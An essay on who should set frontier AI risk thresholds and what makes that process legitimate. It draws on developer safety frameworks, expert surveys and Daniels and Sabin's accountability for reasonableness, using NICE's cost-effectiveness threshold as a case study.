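# Procedural legitimacy in setting frontier AI risk thresholds and screening conflicted experts

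## What is a frontier AI risk threshold, and who sets it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models are useful in medicine, science and software, but many of the same abilities can do harm. A model that helps chemists design a medicine may also help a terrorist design a toxin. Someone therefore has to decide how much danger is too much to continue training a model or release it to the public. A risk threshold is such a limit, set in advance. Experts who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the limit, so setting it is a matter of political philosophy as much as engineering. It raises the question of legitimacy, the standing that gives even people who disagree with a decision reason to accept it as binding.

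### Risk, capability and compute

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead unchanged. Civil aviation has long used such thresholds. Under US guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a possible equivalent for AI, under which a system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

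A capability threshold is a stated ability that stands in for a level of risk. When a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a current example. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

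A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The law classes a model above that figure as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Developers can easily measure computation and forecast it before training, but it is a poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination.

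### The case for stating the risk itself

By 2024, developers had begun to publish capability thresholds, but did not appear to have clear limits on how much risk they would accept. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued that year for risk thresholds, because computation and capability are only proxies for risk. A model may be able to give instructions for a weapon and yet add little danger, because the people who would misuse it have no access to it or because society has good defences. They also argued that a limit stated as risk puts different dangers into the same units, such as expected deaths, so a developer can notice when it tolerates more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Finally, choosing the limit beforehand makes it harder for a developer to decide, once an expensive model is finished, that whatever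 risk it carries is acceptable.

Nobody can yet estimate the risk well, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes may be very rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A strict limit gives developers a reason to estimate low, and uncertain methods leave them plenty of room to do so. One remedy in the paper is to split the work, so that one assessor estimates how much a model helps with acquiring a biological weapon, another estimates how much it helps with releasing one, and so on for the other steps.

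The resulting recommendation was a compromise. A developer should first state how much risk it will accept, then model how particular capabilities could lead to harm, and from that work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed its limit. It should base its decisions mainly on capability. Until methods for estimating risk improve, the estimates should inform its decisions but not settle them.

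Koessler and colleagues argue briefly that regulators should choose the limit, because the harms fall on society at large and regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy than companies. The claim about incentives is hard to dispute, but the claim about legitimacy needs more support than they give it. A regulator can also be secretive, reason badly, or listen too much to the industry. Apart from remarking that some regulators consult the public, Koessler and colleagues don't explain what would make a regulator's decision deserve acceptance from people who think it is wrong.

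### Two more expected deaths a year

An invented case shows why measurement cannot settle where to set a risk threshold. Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and all the experts agree on the facts. Without the release, the chance that an event kills 1,000 people in a given year is 0.1%. With the release, it is 0.3%. Expected deaths are the chance multiplied by the number who would die, so they rise from 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 a year to 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 a year. In almost every year nobody would die, but the event would happen on average about once every 333 years instead of once every 1,000.

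One expert would allow the release. She expects the model to speed up medical research and save far more than two lives a year, and she points out that people accept more deaths from driving. A colleague accepts her figures but would still refuse, because a thousand deaths at once damage a society in ways that a thousand scattered deaths do not. Some regulators have reasoned the same way. Under the Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues report, an accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of one in 100,000, but an accident that kills 1,000 may have only one in a billion. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times less likely, so the limit allows it only a hundredth as many expected deaths. Another expert would let the developer proceed only after it had taken every further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to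 the benefit, a test British safety regulators call "as low as reasonably practicable". A fourth asks who gets the cures and who bears the risk, since people with no use for the model are also exposed to the risk.

None of them has misread the evidence. More research might change the 0.3% figure, but it would not settle how they should weigh a cure against a catastrophe.

Borrowing a limit from another industry still requires choosing which limit to borrow. For events that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit on the transport of dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one in a million is acceptable. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter at both levels. The hypothetical release, which adds a chance of one in 500, is unacceptable under both countries' limits. A model that added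 a chance of one in a million would be acceptable under the British limit but 1,000 times above the level the Swiss limits treat as unacceptable. It is unclear how far a limit for tunnels can guide decisions about a product used worldwide.

Even the starting figure of 0.1% depends on whether the developer counts all the risk from its model or only the risk the model adds to what would exist without it. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the developer can argue that its own release adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that, under this reasoning, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

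Real disputes are harder because experts do not agree on the numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and includes both setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept among the unresolved problems it reviews. This uncertainty calls for a further value judgement about how wide a margin of safety to keep when an estimate may be badly wrong.

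### Who sets thresholds now

Developers mostly set frontier AI risk thresholds themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They remained free to define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use a model. The governments at the summit said they also intended to identify such thresholds. Other companies joined later, and twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. Most define their thresholds by capability. Eight of the twelve also describe conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

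OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training, partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and said that the framework would be revised. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first that OpenAI had placed at that level, and that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI told the public within a day of its first finding. But it had written the threshold, run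 the evaluations, judged the result and chosen the response, and it announced changes to the rules while it was applying them.

Anthropic has moved further from its starting point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its reason, given in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

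That version has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic will treat the last as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic, itself a leading developer, also writes that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which arguments for safety are adequate.

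Anthropic's experience also qualifies the main argument for capability thresholds, that they are easier to test than risk. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. The result depends more on who is judging as a model gets closer to a threshold.

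Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards earlier, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Legislators have preferred compute thresholds. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one ten times higher than the EU's. These thresholds determine which developers have legal duties, but not how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice and US state laws such as California's leave much of that question to the developers' own frameworks.

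A government can also consider individual models, which was the subject of a US order in June 2026. Koessler and colleagues had suggested that a developer might have to notify a regulator when a model exceeds a threshold, and that the regulator might hold a veto. For Astra, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing the model's capabilities, which gives the agencies a smaller role than deciding whether it is released.

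### How much risk the frameworks allow

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

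Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any competitor on each point would have scored 51%, so much of the shortfall does not come from technical obstacles. Six other signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither says what probability of such an event it would accept. No company combined probability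 and severity in a single tolerance. Almost all scores for seeking outside guidance or public input on the limit were zero.

Stelling and colleagues also found the problem of the starting figure in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards against what competitors do, and the study warns that such clauses could allow standards to fall across the industry.

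The scores warrant caution because they measure what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a terse document scores badly, and because the standard they apply comes from industries with decades of practice. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. Anthropic's newer framework does not obviously change that finding for the company, since it now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves specific legal thresholds to separate documents.

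### What experts would prefer

Few specialists on the question favour the present arrangement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest to AI researchers outside it. Participants came in similar proportions from universities, the public sector, companies and civil society. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 answered the question of who should set thresholds.

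| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest agreement of all 98. As worded in the survey, the result has the panel itself decide, which conflicts with the view that regulators are the most legitimate actors, although Schuett is an author of both papers. The two would be compatible if the panel advised and a regulator decided.

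Participants rated academic and research institutions highest as sources of input (1.43), AI companies a little lower (1.12) and the public lowest (0.66). Some added that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a fair reason not to ask the public to estimate the 0.3%, but a much weaker reason not to ask whether two expected deaths a year are worth the benefits. Participants only mildly supported any method for setting a risk threshold, giving almost equal ratings to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

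Participants agreed far more strongly on what could go wrong. They gave a score of 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest, such as a financial stake in the outcome, can influence how thresholds are set. Only the demand that outsiders be able to verify thresholds scored higher, at 1.56. Participants also worried that companies would play down risks to stay within the limits (1.44). They were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they distrusted the estimates.

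The survey has its own bias. It did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and more than half of those invited did not take part. It records what specialists would accept, which is weak evidence of what the people exposed to the risk would accept. The outside researchers invited included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Someone has to choose between the experts in the invented case, but neither technical knowledge nor ownership of the model clearly gives anyone the right to choose for the people who would bear the risk. Whoever chooses will also depend on experts for the 0.1% and the 0.3%, and developers employ many of the people best able to provide such figures. Research on thresholds can also involve financial ties to developers. Koessler and colleagues, who argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, declare in their paper that one author's spouse holds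 equity in a frontier AI company.

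## Why would a fair procedure make a threshold legitimate?

The experts in the invented case cannot all get the limit they want. Those who lose could still have a reason to accept the limit chosen, if the people who set it did so fairly. Philosophers have worked this idea out most fully for health care, where public bodies sometimes refuse to pay for treatments that would prolong a patient's life. The best-known version is accountability for reasonableness, developed by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin.

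### Correct, lawful, popular or legitimate

A legitimate decision can be wrong. Suppose a public agency hears from everyone concerned, publishes its reasons and forbids the release that would have added two expected deaths a year. Later research shows that the model would have saved thousands of patients. The agency made a mistake, but the developer still had reason to obey, as a company has reason to obey a court that rules against it after a fair trial. If a chief executive instead picked a limit at random, it might be the best possible one, but it would not be legitimate, because nobody else would have reason to treat it as binding.

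A lawful decision can still lack legitimacy. For example, a statute might let a minister set a risk threshold in private after talking only to developers. Courts would uphold the threshold, but people exposed to the risk could fairly ask why they should see it as more than an order.

Public acceptance is different again. If a developer hides alarming test results, most people polled may be content with its threshold only because they don't know about those results. Daniels (2018), in *Combining A4R and MCDA in priority setting for health*, suggests surveys may be the main way to measure gains in legitimacy. He is less sure about using them to measure fairness, and asks what to conclude if the people who find a decision fairer also hold racist or misogynist views.

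### The argument from disagreement

Daniels and Sabin start from the fact that every health system has a limited budget, so someone has to decide which treatments it will not cover.

The next premise is that reasonable people disagree about the principles for deciding. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) observes that some people would give the worst off more priority than others would, and that some would add up benefits across many patients in ways that others reject. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano's (2017) critique of the argument, lists three conflicts that Daniels treats as typical: how much priority the sickest patients should get if the same money would do more good elsewhere, when modest benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few, and whether everyone should have a fair chance of some benefit or the money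 should go where it achieves most.

The argument then depends on the premise that no shared principle is precise enough to answer such questions. Some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but Daniels says these principles proved too general and unclear in practice. His own theory of justice has the same limitation. It holds that health care is special because health protects people's opportunities to pursue their plans in life, and Badano explains that a wide range of answers to the three questions would fit that idea equally well.

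Daniels holds that people who cannot agree on principles can still agree on a fair procedure, and that its results are legitimate for them. For example, if a health service refuses to pay for a patient's drug but publishes its reasons, the patient can check whether they concern the drug's effects or something improper. If she recognises the reasons as relevant, she knows that the service considered her claim and gave another claim more weight. If she has new evidence, she can get the decision reopened. She may still believe that the service is wrong. But other patients hold conflicting views that are equally reasonable, and she can hardly claim a right to have hers prevail.

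The last premise needs the most support, because people also disagree about procedures, including who should sit on a committee and what counts as relevant. Some evidence from AI supports it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed more strongly on mixed panels and outside verification than on any method for choosing the threshold. But they were specialists, and the argument has to hold for everyone who bears the risk.

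### The four conditions

Daniels and Sabin turn the idea of a fair procedure into four conditions. The wording varies a little between their publications and those of their followers, but the content is stable:

- Publicity: decisions that set limits, and the reasons for them, must be accessible to the public.
- Relevance: the decisions must rest on evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting a population's varied health needs with limited resources.
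- Appeal: there must be a way to challenge decisions and settle disputes, including a chance to revise a decision in the light of further evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Daniels defines fair-minded people as those who look for terms of cooperation they can justify to one another. Enforcement in this list means making the decision-makers follow the procedure, not making other people obey the result.

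The conditions do not require anyone to write rationing principles in advance. Daniels expects decision-makers to develop their reasons case by case, as courts do, while the public learns from the published record. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) adds that wider requirements of justice constrain the decisions, so a discriminatory decision is unacceptable even if the procedure was sound.

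### How NICE decides

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which medicines are worth their cost. Daniels and Sabin write that their account helped shape how NICE handles social values, and Badano notes that Daniels usually presents NICE as a successful application of it.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health. A medicine that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.75 for two years adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 QALYs. If it costs £16,000 more than current care, the extra cost is £32,000 per QALY gained.

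For about two decades NICE compared such figures with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine below the range would normally be recommended, and one above it would not count as cost-effective, so the medicine in the example would have failed. Within the range, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation. Badano (2017) lists other factors that could count in a medicine's favour, including the severity of the disease and extra priority for children or disadvantaged groups.

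NICE publishes its recommendations with the committee's reasoning. Before a recommendation becomes final, the manufacturer and the patient and professional groups that took part can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the question normally goes back to the committee. These grounds give little help to a patient who thinks the £30,000 threshold is too low.

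People can also challenge a regulator's choice of procedure in court, but the scope for doing so is narrow. In 2020 a patient with phenylketonuria, a rare metabolic disorder, challenged NICE's choice of procedure for assessing the drug sapropterin (Stilitz and White, 2020). The patient wanted NICE to use its procedure for highly specialised treatments, but lost in both the High Court and the Court of Appeal. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal upholds regulatory judgment in technical field* (2020) explains that the patient needed to show that NICE had been wrong on three of seven criteria. The law firm concludes that courts will not lightly find that a regulator has misapplied its criteria. The judges suggested, however, that NICE should set out the criteria in language that patients can easily understand.

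NICE's recommendations also bind the NHS, which must fund a recommended medicine, normally within three months of the final guidance, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Impact assessment*. But Daniels and Sabin use "enforcement" to mean ensuring that the decision-maker follows a fair procedure, and this funding duty does not ensure that NICE does so.

### How ministers changed the threshold

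NICE's threshold has a weaker procedural basis than the decisions NICE makes under it. NICE began in 1999 without an explicit threshold. The range it adopted in 2004 reflected its committees' past decisions, and the Department describes the range as a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

The range stayed the same until a trade deal changed it. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the net prices that the NHS pays for new medicines by 25%, and in return the United States would keep its tariffs on British medicines at zero. Part of the increase was to come from a higher NICE threshold of £25,000 to £35,000. Ministers had no power to impose a threshold, so they proposed to change the regulations and opened a five-week consultation. *Changes to NICE regulations*, the Department of Health and Social Care's consultation document, argued that the threshold should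 take account of industrial policy, economic growth and investment, which it called matters for the elected government. It also proposed that NICE should no longer have to consult on procedural changes that followed from a minister's direction.

The consultation asked about the new power but not about whether the threshold should rise. One question was also badly framed. When asked whether the power should be limited to the threshold, 57% of the 203 respondents disagreed, some because they opposed any such power and others because they wanted a wider one. The responses on removing the duty to consult were clearer, with 155 of the 203 opposed. The government acknowledged the opposition in its response, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), and went ahead with both proposals. The government argued that NICE could not meaningfully consult on the threshold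 because it was for ministers to decide.

The regulations came into force on 24 March 2026, and the new range took effect in April. For medicines already under assessment that needed the higher range, NICE planned to add £5,000 automatically to the maximum cost per QALY that the committee had chosen.

Whether patients gained overall is disputed. NICE had expected the change to allow three to five more medicines a year, according to *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* in The Pharmaceutical Journal. In November 2026 the manufacturers' trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). But money spent on new medicines is not available for other care. An analysis in The BMJ, summarised by BMJ Group, estimated that without extra funding the deal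 would divert about £45 billion by 2036 and could lead to 229,000 deaths. A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that these figures depend on a contested estimate of how much health patients lose when the NHS cuts other spending.

The change does poorly against the four conditions. On publicity, the government published the consultation responses, an impact assessment of the regulations and the text of the deal, but it withheld its assessment of the deal's own impact. It argued that release could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests. *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, published by pharmaphorum, reports that the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, to investigate in September 2026. They complained that the government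 had published no estimate of the total cost beyond the current spending period.

Relevance is harder to judge. As Daniels describes the condition, reasons must bear on meeting health needs fairly, and tariffs on exports do not. A patient who waits longer for an operation because of the deal could reasonably reject tariffs as a justification. The government could reply that exports support the economy that pays for the NHS. Who is right depends on whether the decision belongs to health policy or to economic policy as a whole, and the relevance condition does not settle that.

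The change offered no appeal against the number itself. Pharmacy Business reported that two campaign groups threatened to seek judicial review of the new regulations, but such a review mainly tests whether a decision is lawful. Ministers can revise the threshold, and they promised to engage with interested parties "as appropriate" before using the power again, which lets them decide whom to hear. The government also weakened enforcement of the procedure by removing a legal duty to consult.

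The best-known example of accountability for reasonableness mainly concerns decisions that apply an existing threshold, but for frontier AI the threshold itself is in dispute.

### What the critics dispute

The bioethicist Annette Rid doubts that such a procedure is enough to make a decision fair. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid finds Daniels remarkably unclear about which kind of fairness he means. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of procedural justice. Two children sharing a cake have an independent standard of fairness, equal shares, and they reliably meet it if one cuts and the other chooses. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, convicting only the guilty, but it can fail to meet it. A fair lottery has no independent standard for who should win, so any result it produces is fair.

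Rid concludes that accountability for reasonableness is not a clear case of any of these types of procedural justice. It comes closest to what Rid calls "constrained pure procedural justice". On a natural reading, the procedure works like a lottery held within limits set beforehand on grounds of justice. That fits Daniels and Sabin's remark that decisions must not be discriminatory. For AI, such a limit might rule out a threshold that exposes one population to serious risk solely for the benefit of another, whatever the committee's reasons. Rid also thinks the four conditions must be amended and specified in more detail before they can deliver fair results. But this objection concerns Daniels's claim that the results are fair, which is stronger than the claim that they are legitimate, because a loser can have reason to accept a decision without agreeing that it is fair.

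Badano's objections apply more directly to risk thresholds. The first is that the relevance condition gives cost-effectiveness too large a role. Cost-effectiveness analysis adds up gains and losses across a population, so a small benefit to each of many people can outweigh a large loss to a few. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Badano argues that this treats a group as if it were one person who could accept a loss now for a larger gain later, when in fact some people bear the loss and others enjoy the gain. In Badano's view, the relevance condition cannot limit the role of cost-effectiveness, because a fair-minded committee could not exclude it as irrelevant when it plainly matters to getting value for money.

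A risk threshold stated in expected deaths also adds up harms across people. It counts the two added deaths a year as the same loss whether the victims used the model or never had access to it. A committee could satisfy the relevance condition and still ignore that difference.

The second objection is that committee members must decide hard cases by intuition, because Daniels's procedure admits many relevant considerations but provides no rule for weighing them. Members often cannot fully explain such judgements, and Badano warns that custom and vested interests can therefore shape them undetected. In health care, the concern is lobbying by drug companies. The danger is at least as serious in AI, where a few developers have a great deal at stake in each decision and hold much of the relevant evidence.

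Daniels offered a partial reply in 2018. He accepted that critics had found the relevance condition vague, and proposed combining his procedure with multi-criteria decision analysis, in which decision-makers agree on explicit criteria for comparing options. A broad group of stakeholders would choose the criteria. In a common form of the method, each criterion also gets a numerical weight. The group would still need intuition to choose the weights, but it would have to write them down, so outsiders could see whether the weights changed when a particular company's product came up. Daniels adds that companies should take part but not dominate, and that more research is needed on how to ensure this.

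Another criticism is that the four conditions are inadequate because they exclude some reasons before the discussion starts. A person whose objection to a technology is religious may have to leave out her real reason, or put it in terms that others find acceptable. On this view, a committee should hear every kind of reason and judge it on merits such as consistency and plausibility, and the public should take part at every stage. Fewer people would then feel shut out, but the relevance condition assures people who lose that the decision rests on grounds they could accept, and much of that assurance would be lost.

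### Whether the procedure works

Daniels and Sabin also predict, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* summarises it, that transparent and consistent procedures with public reasons will make decisions more acceptable to the people they affect. Researchers have mostly studied the procedures themselves rather than this effect. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a review of empirical work, found 16 studies that evaluated how health bodies set priorities. Twelve used accountability for reasonableness, but 11 of the 16 looked only at features of the procedure. Such studies can show whether a body met the conditions, but not whether meeting them gave anyone a reason to accept a decision, or even made people more willing to accept it. In 2018, Daniels called for better research on the effects of compliance.

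The studies do show that bodies often fall short of the conditions for a fair procedure. In Uganda, *How Are New Vaccines Prioritized in Low-Income Countries?* found that decision-makers tried to meet the conditions for two vaccines but did not fully succeed with either. The only channel for complaints seemed to be the media. On malaria treatment, *Priority setting for the implementation of artemisinin-based combination therapy policy in Tanzania* found that the enforcement condition was not met. It called for an independent body to guarantee a fair process, partly because of concern about lobbying by drug companies.

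Kenya's advisory panel on health benefits had a manual covering how members should decide, consult and handle conflicts of interest. *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* reports that senior politicians then did not adopt the panel's package, so there was no final decision that anyone could appeal. If an AI panel only gives advice, its recommendations could also go unadopted, leaving no final decision to appeal.

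The timing of publication also matters. An Israeli committee on health funding released its transcripts late, and *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* argues that publicity is worthwhile only while the topic is still relevant. A developer that publishes its reasons months after releasing a model would technically meet the publicity condition but leave outsiders little chance to influence the decision.

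Daniels cites modest evidence that revision helps. In a study of two Canadian committees on new technologies, one for cancer and one for heart disease, decisions became more sensitive to differences between patients as the committees revised them. This improvement concerns the quality of the decisions more than their legitimacy in the eyes of those who lost.

### From rationing to AI risk

Most of the argument carries over to AI. Someone has to choose a limit, since forbidding all risk and allowing all risk are also choices. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh benefits such as cures against the risk of catastrophe, and they share no principle that would determine a number. Private companies make many of the decisions, but the argument still applies in principle, since Daniels wrote about private American insurers as well as public agencies.

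The reason for losers to accept the result is harder to apply to AI risk. A health service divides a known budget among its members. A patient who is refused one drug may benefit when the service spends the money on something else, and over her lifetime she may gain from the same rules that count against her now. People exposed to AI risk may get no such benefit in return. Suppose the two expected added deaths a year in the invented case were spread evenly across the world. A country with 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, would bear 0.08 of those deaths a year, and its companies might collect most of the profit. People elsewhere would bear the other 1.92, and they might have no vote in that country, no right of appeal and no use for the model.

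Future people have even less protection. They cannot read the reasons, object to them or demand a revision. The relevance condition can still cover future people, because a committee can ask whether its reasons would be acceptable to someone born 50 years from now. The appeal condition can protect them only if someone has the job of objecting for them.

Both fields have to set thresholds under uncertainty. NICE usually has trials of the drug, whereas nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to estimate their frequency. But the dispute over the 229,000 deaths shows that health officials can also lack a settled estimate of the harm a threshold will do. The procedure can still work with weak estimates if the decision-makers publish how uncertain they are and how much margin they have added. It fails if a developer keeps the evidence to itself, because then nobody else can judge whether the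 reasons hold.

Irreversibility is a more serious difficulty. NICE can correct a refusal, as it did in September 2026 when it cleared the breast cancer drug Enhertu for a further group of patients after a two-year delay. The delay may have seriously harmed some of them, but NICE could still change the rule for later patients. A regulator that wrongly refuses an AI model can also approve it later, although the benefits in the meantime are lost. If it wrongly allows a release, the mistake may be impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall a model whose underlying files are already on thousands of computers, and an appeal cannot undo a pandemic. A chance to challenge a permission is therefore much more valuable before a release than after it.

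### Whether the public must take part

Accountability for reasonableness requires public reasons, but it does not clearly require the public to help make the decision. Experience in health care suggests that it should. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* studied an Ontario programme to reduce waiting times that involved many stakeholders but left out the public. The paper concluded that the programme only partly satisfied the relevance condition, because no one could know whether the experts had identified the reasons the public would have considered relevant.

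Selecting lay members is also a problem. In interviews, members of the Israeli committee opposed giving seats to patient organisations, mainly because they thought the representatives would be biased. Critics of Daniels and Sabin had already asked who decides which people count as fair-minded. The committee's answer let existing members exclude the people with most at stake. A court accepted that patients should be represented, but ruled against the organisations because it thought they already had some representation through another body. The number of lay members also matters, since a single lay member was less effective than three on the committees that Daniels discusses.

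An open consultation is a poor substitute for lay members. The British consultation drew only 47 responses from people giving purely personal views. Six of those 47 (13%) agreed that the ministers' power should cover all of NICE's guidance on health spending, compared with 89% of businesses. Organisations with money at stake have more reason to respond, so a government that counts responses will hear mostly from them.

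For AI, a randomly chosen group could accept the experts' figures and consider whether the benefits of a release justify the added risk, and who should bear that risk. A group from one country would still not represent people abroad.

### Elected or expert authority

A rival view is that a threshold is legitimate because elected politicians chose it. The British government relied on this view when it took control of the NICE threshold, and NICE agreed that in a service funded by general taxation the elected government should decide overall spending. Voters who dislike the decision had an equal say in choosing the government and can remove it. This view can also explain cases that fit poorly with accountability for reasonableness. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, seems legitimate even though the process that produced it was far from a deliberation in which everyone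 gave only reasons that all could accept.

Elections are less suited to catastrophic risk. In the invented case, the release adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, or about 0.8 percentage points over a four-year term. A government that allowed the release would therefore have a more than 99% chance of facing the voters without the release having caused a disaster. The benefits would be visible much sooner. An election also gives people in other countries no reason to accept the result.

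Others would leave the threshold to experts. Many respondents to the British consultation feared political interference and wanted evidence to determine the threshold. Experts face less electoral pressure, and they can judge whether a study is sound. Evidence can show how much other care the NHS gives up at £35,000 per QALY, but whether tariff-free exports are worth that loss is a value judgment. Similarly, AI experts can estimate a risk without settling whether it is worth taking, and many of them work for the companies whose models they would judge.

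One compromise is to let elected politicians set the threshold and experts apply it. Britain now does roughly this, since ministers set the threshold and NICE keeps control of its other methods. Several respondents pointed out that the threshold cannot be separated from those methods. If NICE changed how it discounts future health benefits, for example, some medicines that now fail would pass, even though the threshold stayed the same.

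The same would happen with AI. A parliament might decide that no release may add more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. The invented model would fail if the technical agency compared it with a world without such models, but pass if the agency assumed that a rival was about to release an equally dangerous one. The agency's choice of comparison would then determine whether the model passed, so the agency would owe the public reasons for that choice, just as the parliament would owe reasons for the limit.

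## What must be published, and which reasons count?

A developer can publish a lot about a model without explaining why anyone should accept its risk. In the invented case, "we will release the model" is a decision, and the rise in the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.3% is data. To give a reason, the developer would have to explain why faster medical research is worth two more expected deaths a year, and why people with no use for the model should share the danger. The publicity condition covers decisions and reasons, but outsiders also need enough data to judge whether the reasons hold.

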